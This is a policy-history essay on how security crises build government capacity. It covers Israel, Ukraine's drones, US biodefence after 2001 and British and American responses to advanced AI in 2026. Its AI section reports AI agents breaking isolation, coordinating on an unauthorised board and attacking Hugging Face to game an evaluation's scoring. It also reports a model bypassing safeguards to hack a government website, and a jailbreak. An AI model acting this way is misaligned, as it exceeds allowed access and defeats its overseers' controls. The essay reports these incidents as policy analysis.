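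Israeli officials credit Talpiot graduates with important work on weapons, and several graduates founded successful technology companies. Nobody knows how much of this the programme caused, because people who pass such a demanding selection process would probably have done well anywhere. Technical talent also did not guarantee warning of an attack. On 7 October 2023, Hamas attackers broke through a border barrier equipped with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns.

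Syria had at least as much reason for alarm, having lost the Golan Heights to Israel in 1967 and failed to recover them in 1973. Its government developed chemical weapons but did not build an innovative arms industry, and it bought or borrowed most of its equipment from the Soviet Union. Waldner would blame the popular alliance that the regime had to keep paying. Another possible reason, under the theory of systemic vulnerability, is that Syria had some oil and received large sums from Arab oil producers after the 1973 war, so its rulers could survive without a more productive economy.

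But Israel also had generous foreign support, as did South Korea and Taiwan in their early years, so foreign money evidently doesn't always remove the incentive to build capacity. The terms of the support, or the universities and officials the recipient already has, may matter more than the amount. Either way, scarcity looks like the weakest of the theory's three conditions.

### Ukraine's drone makers

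Ukraine built its wartime technology bodies much faster than Israel built Talpiot. Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. By July the Ministry of Digital Transformation, the army's General Staff and a public fundraising platform had started the Army of Drones, a scheme to buy drones and train operators. In April 2023 the government opened Brave1, which several ministries run with the armed forces. It gives grants to developers, puts them in touch with military units and arranges tests. In 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones and other unmanned systems.

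The government also removed import taxes on many components and allowed drone makers a profit of up to 25% on state contracts. Officials counted seven domestic drone manufacturers at the time of the invasion and about 500 by 2025. They put production at about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025.

Units can earn points by submitting video of confirmed hits and spend them on equipment in an online market that Brave1 opened in 2025. This gives manufacturers quick evidence of what works, which OSRD had to send scientists to the front to find out. But the system is biased towards results that a camera can record, and a unit that keeps a supply road open may have little to film.

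The speed owed a lot to earlier work. Volunteers had been building and flying drones since Russia first attacked in 2014, and the digital ministry, founded in 2019, already had staff who could launch a new service quickly. Ukraine also had many engineers, and small drones use cheap commercial parts, a large share of them from China. A fighter aircraft or an air defence missile would have taken much longer, and Ukraine still depended on its allies for both.

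Ukraine fits the theory of creative insecurity, although almost any theory would predict some innovation from a country fighting for survival. It fits the argument for narrow coalitions less well. Hundreds of firms, volunteer groups, private donors, several ministries and foreign governments took part, and the variety probably helped, because units could try many designs and drop the bad ones. Yet a small group around Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister who became defence minister in January 2026, had the president's confidence and could bypass the usual procedures. As in South Korea, the coalition was narrow only if one counts the people who made the decisions and leaves out the others they needed.

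The same threat did not improve everything the state did. Ukraine struggled to recruit enough soldiers, yet it did not lower the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 until April 2024, more than two years into the war. Voters were enthusiastic about drones but less willing to have their sons conscripted.

Control over military spending also remained uncertain. In July 2025 parliament put the country's main anti-corruption agencies under the authority of the prosecutor general, a political appointee. Ukrainians protested in several cities despite the war, and the European Union objected. Under pressure from protesters and foreign donors, parliament restored the agencies' independence nine days later. Within days the agencies announced that they had uncovered a scheme to overcharge the state for drones.

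## Terrorism, anthrax and biodefence, 2001 to 2021

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and led to the largest reorganisation of the US government in half a century. In the following weeks, letters containing anthrax spores killed five more people, and the government soon began paying for new vaccines against biological weapons. Unlike Ukraine in 2022, the United States already had well-funded agencies for most of this work, and its biggest reform mainly moved them within the government.

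### Twenty-two agencies in one department

President George W. Bush did not at first want a new department for homeland security. In October 2001 he instead created a small Office of Homeland Security in the White House under Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania. Bush's aides argued that Ridge's daily access to the president gave him all the authority he needed. Mitch Daniels, the budget director, warned that if Ridge answered to Congress, "a committee of 535 people" would be in charge of the war on terrorism.

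Ridge's office had about 50 professionals and achieved little, but *The Disaster after 9/11* (Perrow, 2006) argues that it was the most promising option. Before the attacks, the FBI and the CIA had failed to share what they knew. Perrow thinks an official with the president's full support could have made them cooperate by threatening their budgets and their managers' jobs. Ridge never had that support, so the arrangement was never really tested. He had to clear everything with the White House chief of staff, and in October 2001 the White House cut an FBI request for extra counterterrorism money from $1.5 billion to $531 million.

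Some members of Congress wanted a department with its own legal powers. A commission under two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, had proposed a homeland security agency early in 2001, before the attacks. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill for a full department that October. In June 2002 Bush changed course and proposed an even larger merger, which Congress approved in November.

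The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 with 22 existing agencies and nearly a quarter of a million employees. It took the Customs Service and the Secret Service from the Treasury, the Coast Guard from the Transportation Department, and an animal disease laboratory from the Agriculture Department. It also absorbed the previously independent Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The FBI and the CIA stayed outside, so the merger did little to fix their failure to share information.

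Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, give two reasons for Bush's reversal. He did not want to be on the losing side of a major issue, and the merger served domestic aims that had little to do with terrorism. The White House promised that the department would need no extra money, although the Congressional Budget Office expected the reorganisation to cost about $3 billion over five years. Without larger budgets, agencies that gained security duties had to take resources from their older work. Cohen and colleagues also note that the White House considered including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, which is hard to explain if security was the only aim. They accept that nobody can yet show how deliberate this was.

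According to Cuéllar's *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, a bipartisan group of legislators tried and failed to keep the Coast Guard out of the Department of Homeland Security to protect its environmental and safety work. FEMA's slow response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 seemed to confirm fears that the merger would weaken agencies' older duties. Critics blamed the merger for separating FEMA from the president and diverting its attention to terrorism, and Congress restored some of its independence in 2006. But FEMA might have failed anyway, because several of its leaders had little experience with disasters.

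The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, placed the new department on its list of high-risk programmes in 2003. According to HSToday, by 2013 GAO saw considerable progress in combining the agencies and narrowed its concern to management. Speaking for GAO, Currie (2025) told Congress in *Department of Homeland Security* that problems with computer systems and finances had persisted since 2003. The department had not fully carried out 459 of GAO's recommendations. For example, GAO asked it in 2021 to agree on common terms for "targeted violence", and officials were still reviewing a draft in February 2025.

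The number of open recommendations is a poor measure of performance, because a department with a budget of about $60 billion gets many audits. No one can count the attacks it prevented, either. But the audits show that a merger passed in months can take more than twenty years to finish.

The clearest new capacity was the Transportation Security Administration, created by a separate law in November 2001. It hired more than 50,000 airport screeners in about a year and then moved into the new Department of Homeland Security. But in 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Screening may still deter attackers who don't know how often it fails.

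### Paying for a vaccine that did not exist

The anthrax letters were postmarked 18 September and 9 October 2001. The notes inside had the date of the 11 September attacks and the words "Death to America". At least 22 people fell ill, five of whom died, and about 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Two contaminated mail centres stayed closed for more than two years.

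The only licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, dated from 1970. It required six doses over 18 months and then a booster every year, which made it awkward for civilians in an emergency. In the late 1980s military researchers had found a purer alternative, based on a single anthrax protein, that protected animals with fewer doses. In 2002 and 2003 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), hired two companies to develop this vaccine in case one failed.

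Companies had little reason to invest their own money in such products, because the government was almost the only customer and might not buy them. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 therefore offered companies a guaranteed market, with $5.6 billion over ten years. The Department of Homeland Security first had to determine that a germ or chemical was a material threat to the country. With the president's approval, the Department of Health and Human Services could then promise to buy a fixed quantity of a product at a fixed price, up to eight years before regulators were likely to license it.

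Under BioShield, the government paid only on delivery, so a company's expected income was the contract's value multiplied by the chance of delivering. This removed the risk that nobody would buy a finished product, but the company still bore the cost if development failed.

In November 2004 the health department awarded the first BioShield contract to VaxGen, one of the two companies already developing the anthrax vaccine. VaxGen promised 75 million doses for $877.5 million, with the first 25 million due within two years. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) examines why the deal failed. One government official had put the chance of success at 80% to 90% without formally assessing how mature the vaccine was. A key VaxGen official put it at 10% to 15%. Industry experts later told GAO that a vaccine at that stage had about a 30% chance of succeeding and was five to eight years from completion.

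VaxGen's expected income was about $746 million at the midpoint of the government's range for the chance of success, $263 million at the experts' estimate, and around $110 million at VaxGen's own. VaxGen accepted the contract because it counted on the government to be flexible about the deadline.

The purchase also disrupted the development work it depended on. VaxGen was still testing whether the vaccine would stay stable in storage and was at least a year from finishing its second phase of human trials. Officials at the NIH institute thought it was too early to buy. They later cancelled some of VaxGen's milestones to free money for earlier ones that the company was struggling to meet. VaxGen never had more than 120 staff, and its chief scientist left at a critical stage. Nobody knew at the outset what evidence the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would require before allowing an unlicensed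 vaccine in an emergency, because the FDA did not issue draft guidance until June 2005.

The health department extended the deadline by two years in May 2006. That November the FDA blocked the next trial because VaxGen had not shown that the vaccine was stable enough. VaxGen missed the 18 December deadline to start the trial, and the government cancelled the contract the next day (CIDRAP News, *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract*, 2006). Because payment depended on delivery, the main loss was time. The FDA did not license a two-dose anthrax vaccine until July 2023, and that was an improved version of BioThrax.

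Officials told GAO that they had felt an urgent need to show the public that a better vaccine was coming. But three years had passed since the anthrax letters, long enough to check whether the product was ready. OSRD also took risks in wartime, but it often limited the risk by backing several approaches at once. The government instead awarded its first and largest BioShield contract to one small company.

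By 2006 the government had bought 10 million doses of the old anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, and GAO warned that it could lose more than $100 million a year as the stock expired. Because the armed forces used the same vaccine regularly, GAO recommended a shared stockpile from which they would take the oldest doses first. The Epidemic Intelligence Service, founded in 1951, had avoided similar waste because its officers investigated natural outbreaks between emergencies.

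### BARDA and Operation Warp Speed

On the day VaxGen lost its contract, Bush signed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. It allowed the government to pay up to half of a BioShield contract as a company reached agreed milestones. Suppose a company had a 60% chance of reaching the milestones and a 30% chance of delivering the vaccine. Its expected income would be

(0.6 × ½V) + (0.3 × ½V) = 0.45V

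compared with 0.3V under the original rules. On a contract the size of VaxGen's, that is an increase from $263 million to $395 million. Half the money could also arrive while the company still needed it for trials.

The Act also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). It funds trials, factory preparation and the other expensive work between a laboratory discovery and a licensed product, which NIH had usually left to companies. BARDA could make large advance payments and bypass some antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate. The anthrax letters started this line of policy, but the weaknesses of the first scheme had more influence on BARDA's design. Congress was also concerned about natural epidemics because a dangerous bird flu was spreading in Asia.

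BARDA remained small for more than a decade, and was authorised to spend less than $3 billion from 2014 to 2018. In the spring of 2020 it became the main funder of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, put BARDA's Covid contracts at $26.5 billion by the spring of 2021, about three quarters of it for vaccines. NIH, a much larger agency in normal times, had spent roughly $4 billion.

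Warp Speed supported eight vaccines, six of which it named publicly, and chose candidates from four technologies. It paid companies to run trials and build factories at the same time, accepting that some factories might make a vaccine that did not work. It also ordered doses in advance, and most of the companies received development money as well, whereas VaxGen's contract had offered only the promise of a purchase. Military officers helped with production and distribution.

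The FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. The fastest previous vaccine had taken four years to develop. The FDA used its power to permit unlicensed products in emergencies. Congress had expanded that power in the BioShield Act, which it passed in response to the anthrax attacks but which had its greatest effect against a natural disease.

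BARDA deserves only part of the credit. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech made the first authorised vaccine without American development money, though they had a large advance order. Their vaccine and Moderna's relied on decades of research into messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells. BARDA had closer ties to Moderna, whose messenger RNA vaccine against Zika it had begun funding in 2016. BARDA's main contribution in 2020 was probably its legal powers and contracting staff for work that other agencies seldom did.

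### Covid compared with the Second World War

In February 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the White House economic adviser Peter Navarro invoked the Second World War by calling for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines. Gross and Sampat found that Operation Warp Speed resembled the wartime OSRD in its speed, its funding of several approaches at once and its willingness to pay for production early. The table lists some of the differences they describe.

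| | OSRD | US response to Covid |
|---|---|---|
| Main user | The armed forces | Potentially the whole population |
| Problems | Dozens, from radar to malaria | Mostly vaccines and drugs |
| Who did the funded work | Mainly universities, with many companies | Companies to a much greater degree |
| Check for gaps and duplication | OSRD's divisions and medical committee | No comparable body |
| Foreign cooperation | Close, especially with Britain | None with the Chinese and Russian vaccine programmes |
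| Spending in 2020 dollars | About $7.5 billion in total | $26.5 billion in BARDA contracts by April 2021 |

The difference in users was most obvious once the vaccines were ready, because officials had to distribute them through fifty state governments and a fragmented health system to people who, unlike soldiers, could refuse them. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then.

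Drug trials during the pandemic were much less coordinated than OSRD's penicillin trials. Many separate teams tested hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that turned out not to help, and competed for the same patients. Gross and Sampat also know of no central body that commissioned research on urgent practical questions such as mask design or when to reopen schools. Researchers around the world answered some of these questions on their own initiative. They wrote more than 130,000 papers on Covid in little over a year, and officials had to judge which papers to trust.

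The established science agencies also struggled to speed up. NIH normally asks outside experts to review proposals, which takes months, so it added money to existing grants instead. Gross and Sampat suspect that such routines help explain why BARDA took the lead, but caution that politics may have mattered too. They wrote in June 2021, when most of Warp Speed's internal records were unavailable.

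Congress had by then provided about $4 trillion for the Covid response, less than 1% of which went to research on vaccines and treatments. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion through 2021. On those figures, a vaccine programme several times larger would have paid for itself if it had ended the emergency even a few weeks sooner.

Covid also shows that a government can build technology very quickly without a foreign enemy. International cooperation was harder. Gross and Sampat compare the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to Britain's Tizard mission of 1940, but that mission led to close wartime cooperation, whereas in 2020 governments competed for doses.

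### The source of the letters

The American biodefence effort began with an attack using anthrax that, the FBI eventually concluded, came from inside the US Army. The attack had looked like the work of foreign terrorists. Investigators first suspected Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher whom they later cleared. By 2007 genetic tests had led them to a flask of spores that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher, had created and kept at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, and in 2010 the Department of Justice concluded that he had acted alone.

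Prosecutors suggested that Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, was motivated by fear that the vaccine programme would close. The attacks revived it. If they were right, the attacks happened partly because he expected a scare to bring in money.

No court tested this case. A scientific committee reviewed the laboratory evidence at the FBI's request. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the spores in the letters were genetically similar to those in the flask, but the data did not rule out other sources. The committee did not judge the rest of the investigation, including Ivins's unexplained nights alone in the laboratory before each mailing, and took no position on his guilt. A source inside American biodefence therefore looks likely, though less certain than the prosecutors' summary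 suggests.

The 2001 anthrax letters were probably not an external threat, but they were still a security crisis because leaders believed the country was under attack from abroad. That belief led to new laws and funding, and it also directed some of the new controls at the wrong people.

Before 2001, laboratories had to register with the government if they sent or received certain dangerous pathogens, but not if they only kept them. The Patriot Act of October 2001 barred several groups from handling these pathogens, including people with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. A law of June 2002 required every laboratory that held the pathogens to register and accept inspections, and its staff to pass FBI checks.

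These rules closed gaps, but they would have done little to stop a trusted Army scientist. In 2010 President Barack Obama ordered tighter security for the most dangerous pathogens. The rules did not deal properly with insiders until 2012, more than a decade after the anthrax attacks, when new regulations required laboratories to assess whether staff who handled these pathogens were reliable.

Biodefence money paid for more laboratories. Federal auditors told Congress in October 2007 that the number of laboratories with the highest level of containment had risen from five before the attacks to fifteen, counting at least one still in planning. No federal agency knew how many laboratories there were at the next level down. Critics, including the Rutgers University microbiologist Richard Ebright, argued that every additional laboratory and worker created another opportunity for theft, misuse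 or an accident.

A simple calculation shows why the numbers matter. If each of n people with access has an independent chance p of causing a release in a given year, the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p, each person's yearly chance of causing an incident, is one in 100,000. The yearly risk of at least one incident is then about 1% with 1,000 people and about 9.5% with 10,000. To keep the total risk unchanged as the workforce grows tenfold, vetting and training would have to cut p to about a tenth. Nobody knows the real value of p, but accidents did happen. In 2014 a government laboratory in Atlanta may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. In 2015 the Army found that a base in Utah had for years been sending live anthrax to laboratories that expected dead spores. Nobody fell ill in either case.

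Defenders of the expansion, including Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible for biodefence research, replied that dangerous germs exist whether or not Americans study them. Scientists need secure laboratories to test vaccines, and an outbreak can quickly produce more cases than laboratories can diagnose. In the last three months of 2001, a national network of laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples for anthrax. The Covid pandemic strengthened their case. Remdesivir, an early treatment, came partly from Ebola research at the Army institute where Ivins had worked.

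The reply justifies having such laboratories but does not show how many the country needs. A government cannot weigh the benefit of another laboratory against the added risk unless it knows how many it already has. Out of fear, the government expanded its capacity to develop a dangerous technology faster than its capacity to control it, as happened with atomic energy after 1945.

### The Iraq War and the power of existing factions

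In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, argued at the United Nations that Iraq had biological weapons, and held up a small vial to show how little anthrax had shut down the US Senate. American-led forces invaded Iraq the next month, but searches found no stockpiles of biological weapons. A US commission later found no evidence that Iraq had helped carry out the September 11 attacks.

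In 2025, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, drew a broader argument from the Iraq War. Before the attacks, Bush's government had several camps on foreign policy, none of them dominant. Vice President Dick Cheney and the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted to use American power against hostile regimes. Powell was more cautious, and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, was mainly concerned with Russia and China. The attacks had nothing to do with Iraq, but they made the world look the way Cheney's camp had described it, and that camp gained influence.

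In Shlegeris's account, leaders decided they wanted an invasion and then persuaded voters, who had not been asking for one. The leaders were also thinking beyond the attack that had just happened, since Cheney feared that terrorists might use smallpox to kill millions. Shlegeris infers that a serious but survivable AI disaster could likewise lead to policies only loosely related to the event. If criminals used AI to cause great harm, for example, power might pass to officials who worried mostly about AI systems escaping human control. Those officials could still choose bad policies or carry them out badly.

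Some of the record supports this account. An aide's notes from the afternoon of 11 September record Rumsfeld asking whether to strike Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, at the same time as Osama bin Laden. But Cheney's camp was less isolated than the argument suggests. In 1998 large majorities of both parties in Congress had passed a law making Saddam's removal official American policy. Many voters were also ready to accept a war, though they may not have been demanding one. In Gallup polls, 52% of Americans favoured sending troops to remove Saddam in February 2001, seven months before the attacks, and 74% did so that November.

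The attacks also changed people's minds, so they did not simply strengthen a camp that had always wanted an invasion. As defence secretary in 1991, Cheney had supported the decision to leave Saddam in power after the Gulf War, and he defended it for years afterwards. The political scientist Frank Harvey argues that even Al Gore, Bush's opponent in the 2000 election, would probably have faced similar pressures and gone to war. No one can test that claim, but if it is right, the make-up of Bush's government mattered much less than Shlegeris thinks.

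Some people who replied to Shlegeris thought the argument neglected oil. Another pointed out that 15 of the 19 hijackers were Saudi citizens, yet nobody in power proposed invading Saudi Arabia, because the American economy depended too heavily on its oil. A crisis may remove some political obstacles, but many practical ones remain. One reader doubted the comparison with AI because an AI accident might resemble the collapse of a badly maintained bridge, where the public blames the owners but has no enemy to fight.

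Several of the replies recommended preparing detailed plans before a disaster. That fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, but Iraq suggests that a plan also needs a powerful sponsor. The State Department had spent months preparing for Iraq's reconstruction, but the Pentagon ran the occupation and made little use of that work. American officials then dissolved the Iraqi army, which helped fuel an insurgency.

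The other American responses to the 2001 attacks fit Shlegeris's argument less well. The Department of Homeland Security partly fits, because the proposal came before the attacks and the White House used the merger for other purposes. BioShield hardly fits, because anthrax had killed people and the government tried to buy a better anthrax vaccine. The argument probably works best when officials can choose their target freely and the evidence is secret, as it was with Iraq's weapons.

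### A breach that few people knew about

In 2008 somebody inserted an infected flash drive into a US military laptop in the Middle East. Malware on the drive spread through unclassified and classified networks, where it could have sent data to servers under foreign control. The Pentagon blamed a foreign intelligence agency, and many experts suspected Russia. The clean-up took more than a year. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, first described the breach publicly in 2010.

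The defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009, and it began work in May 2010. It combined two existing military units and shared a headquarters site and a director with the National Security Agency. Gates did not need a new law or a public campaign, and most of the experts were already in place. The coalition behind Cyber Command was much narrower than the one that created the homeland security department, and its solution fit the problem more closely.

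Cyber Command's responsibilities were narrower too. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered a Russian hacking operation that had had access to the networks of several civilian departments for months. The Department of Homeland Security was mainly responsible for protecting those networks, and the hackers had broken into its systems as well.

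## Governments and advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, with an initial £100 million. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, a small team with outside experts that had secured Britain's Covid vaccines in 2020. The AI taskforce started work before any AI system had caused a disaster, much as Henry Tizard's air defence committee had started work in 1935, before the war it was preparing for.

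### Two institutes

The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired the taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its researchers test powerful models, often before release, to see whether they could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen or break into a company's network. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, enough for about three and a half years at that rate.

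AISI is part of the science department and is not a regulator. It cannot demand access to a model or stop a release. At the end of November 2026, the prime minister was still asking companies to be open and offering them AISI's help with testing, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

The Biden administration set up an American counterpart in the Commerce Department in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent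 institute has filled in since. The centre stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

The American centre relies on voluntary agreements with companies, and no law establishes it. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, still consider it the US government's deepest source of AI expertise. Both are fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary while the centre was new, so he may be inclined to favour it. But few other federal offices had tried to build the same skills.

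### Mythos and the June access ban

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model unusually good at finding software flaws. Owners of important software, including Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, used a private version to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. Companies with early access also warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure.

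Trump's officials came into office wanting less regulation, and in January 2025 the president revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that this discarded a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find out what it can be made to do. After Mythos, some officials wanted strict controls. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must do with new drugs. Figures close to Silicon Valley objected.

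Trump's 2 June order was a compromise that started a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Three days later, a national security memorandum directed security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company could switch off a system that American forces relied on. On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the order and called for mandatory outside testing for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research.

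On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly check everyone's nationality. According to Anthropic, the government believed it knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The company replied that the flaw was narrow and that competing models carried the same risks. The Wall Street Journal traced the order to concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House.

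Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the administration also barred OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, from releasing its latest model to the public. Officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

The June ban showed that the government could stop a commercial AI product overnight. The government used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive goods from foreigners, because no law dealt specifically with unsafe models. Foreign governments that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own critical systems also lost access. Just Security points out that the United States had recently declared that no supplier should be able to cut off US forces in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the order "baffling", since the same administration was willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.

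### Escaped agents, an accord and a task force

In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

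In September the public learned that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House. He and six companies signed what he called a "constitution" of standards for policing their own technology, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports. Five weeks later the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were following it.

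Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI, and the force is a task force of officials with 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's responsibilities (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027.

The administration also brought the testing centre closer to the president. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a 12 October report that three senior CAISSI officials would go to work for the White House's science and cybersecurity directors. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics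 worried that politics would influence the centre's findings, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money.

Britain mostly added to its existing capacity. On 12 October the government said that two pilot projects using AI had helped fix over a thousand weaknesses in its own systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes plans to examine how companies and public services could report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through a cybersecurity bill already under way. On 24 October ministers promised AISI another £120 million and set aside £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* lists a further £130 million for cyber defence and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The credits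 will help researchers but make a public safety programme partly dependent on two companies that AISI tests.

At the end of November, AISI's directors warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement in 2027.

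The year's last dispute concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications secret. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses their models had found. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. On 5 December the companies issued *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause in the statement.

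### What was left by December

Governments announced many measures in 2026, but many of them created no lasting capacity. The table lists what each measure could make a company do and what remained of it in early December.

| Measure | What it could require of companies | What remained in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US order on testing, 2 June | Nothing, since sharing models was voluntary | A testing process that relied partly on CAISSI |
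| US access directive, 12 June | Cutting off all foreign nationals | Nothing, apart from the precedent |
| Company accord, 29 September | Whatever the companies enforced on themselves | A signed text with no announced system of monitoring |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Nothing, unless other agencies or Congress act on its advice | A group of officials with a report to write |
| British funding, 24 October | Nothing | More money for an existing institute and plans for a new laboratory |

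The only measure with real force lasted less than three weeks. The British funding is the most likely to produce lasting capacity, because it goes to AISI, which already has trained staff and relationships with the companies. It pays for better knowledge of dangerous models but gives AISI no new power over them.

The American centre fared worst. Within eight months of the Mythos announcement, it had lost two directors, stopped publishing and faced losing senior staff to the White House, while its budget stayed at $10 million. The alarm increased demand for the centre's work but did not obviously increase its ability to do it. This could change quickly if Congress passed Obernolte's bill, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought in July that a major AI law was unlikely in 2026.

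### A domestic hazard and a foreign rival

In June, American officials treated Mythos as a security crisis. But the hazard came from a company in California, and so did the Hugging Face attack. That attack was an accident in a domestic industry, more like the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill than Sputnik.

Officials feared that hackers abroad would use American models, which gives the export directive some logic. They also feared that China would win the race to build the most capable systems, and this second fear worked against the first. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts this remark with Burnham's call for international rules.

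External rivalry therefore gave the American government reason to build AI quickly and to hesitate over controlling it. Fear of the Soviet Union had affected atomic energy policy in much the same way.

For Britain, the same hazard came largely from abroad, though from companies in an allied country. In late November a cyberattack forced its work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not yet identified the attackers. A government that hosts few of the leading developers has less to lose from testing their products strictly and more reason to want independent knowledge of them. That may explain Britain's larger testing budget just as well as any difference in how alarmed its leaders were. Britain also had an institute ready to receive the money, so comparing the two countries' responses in 2026 cannot isolate the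 effect of alarm.

### Who sits on the task force

Clayton is the director of national intelligence and formerly headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. According to Hindustan Times, the charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members.

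None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, where the government's model testers work. Ferguson and Kupor run civilian agencies, and the other two are intelligence and defence officials.

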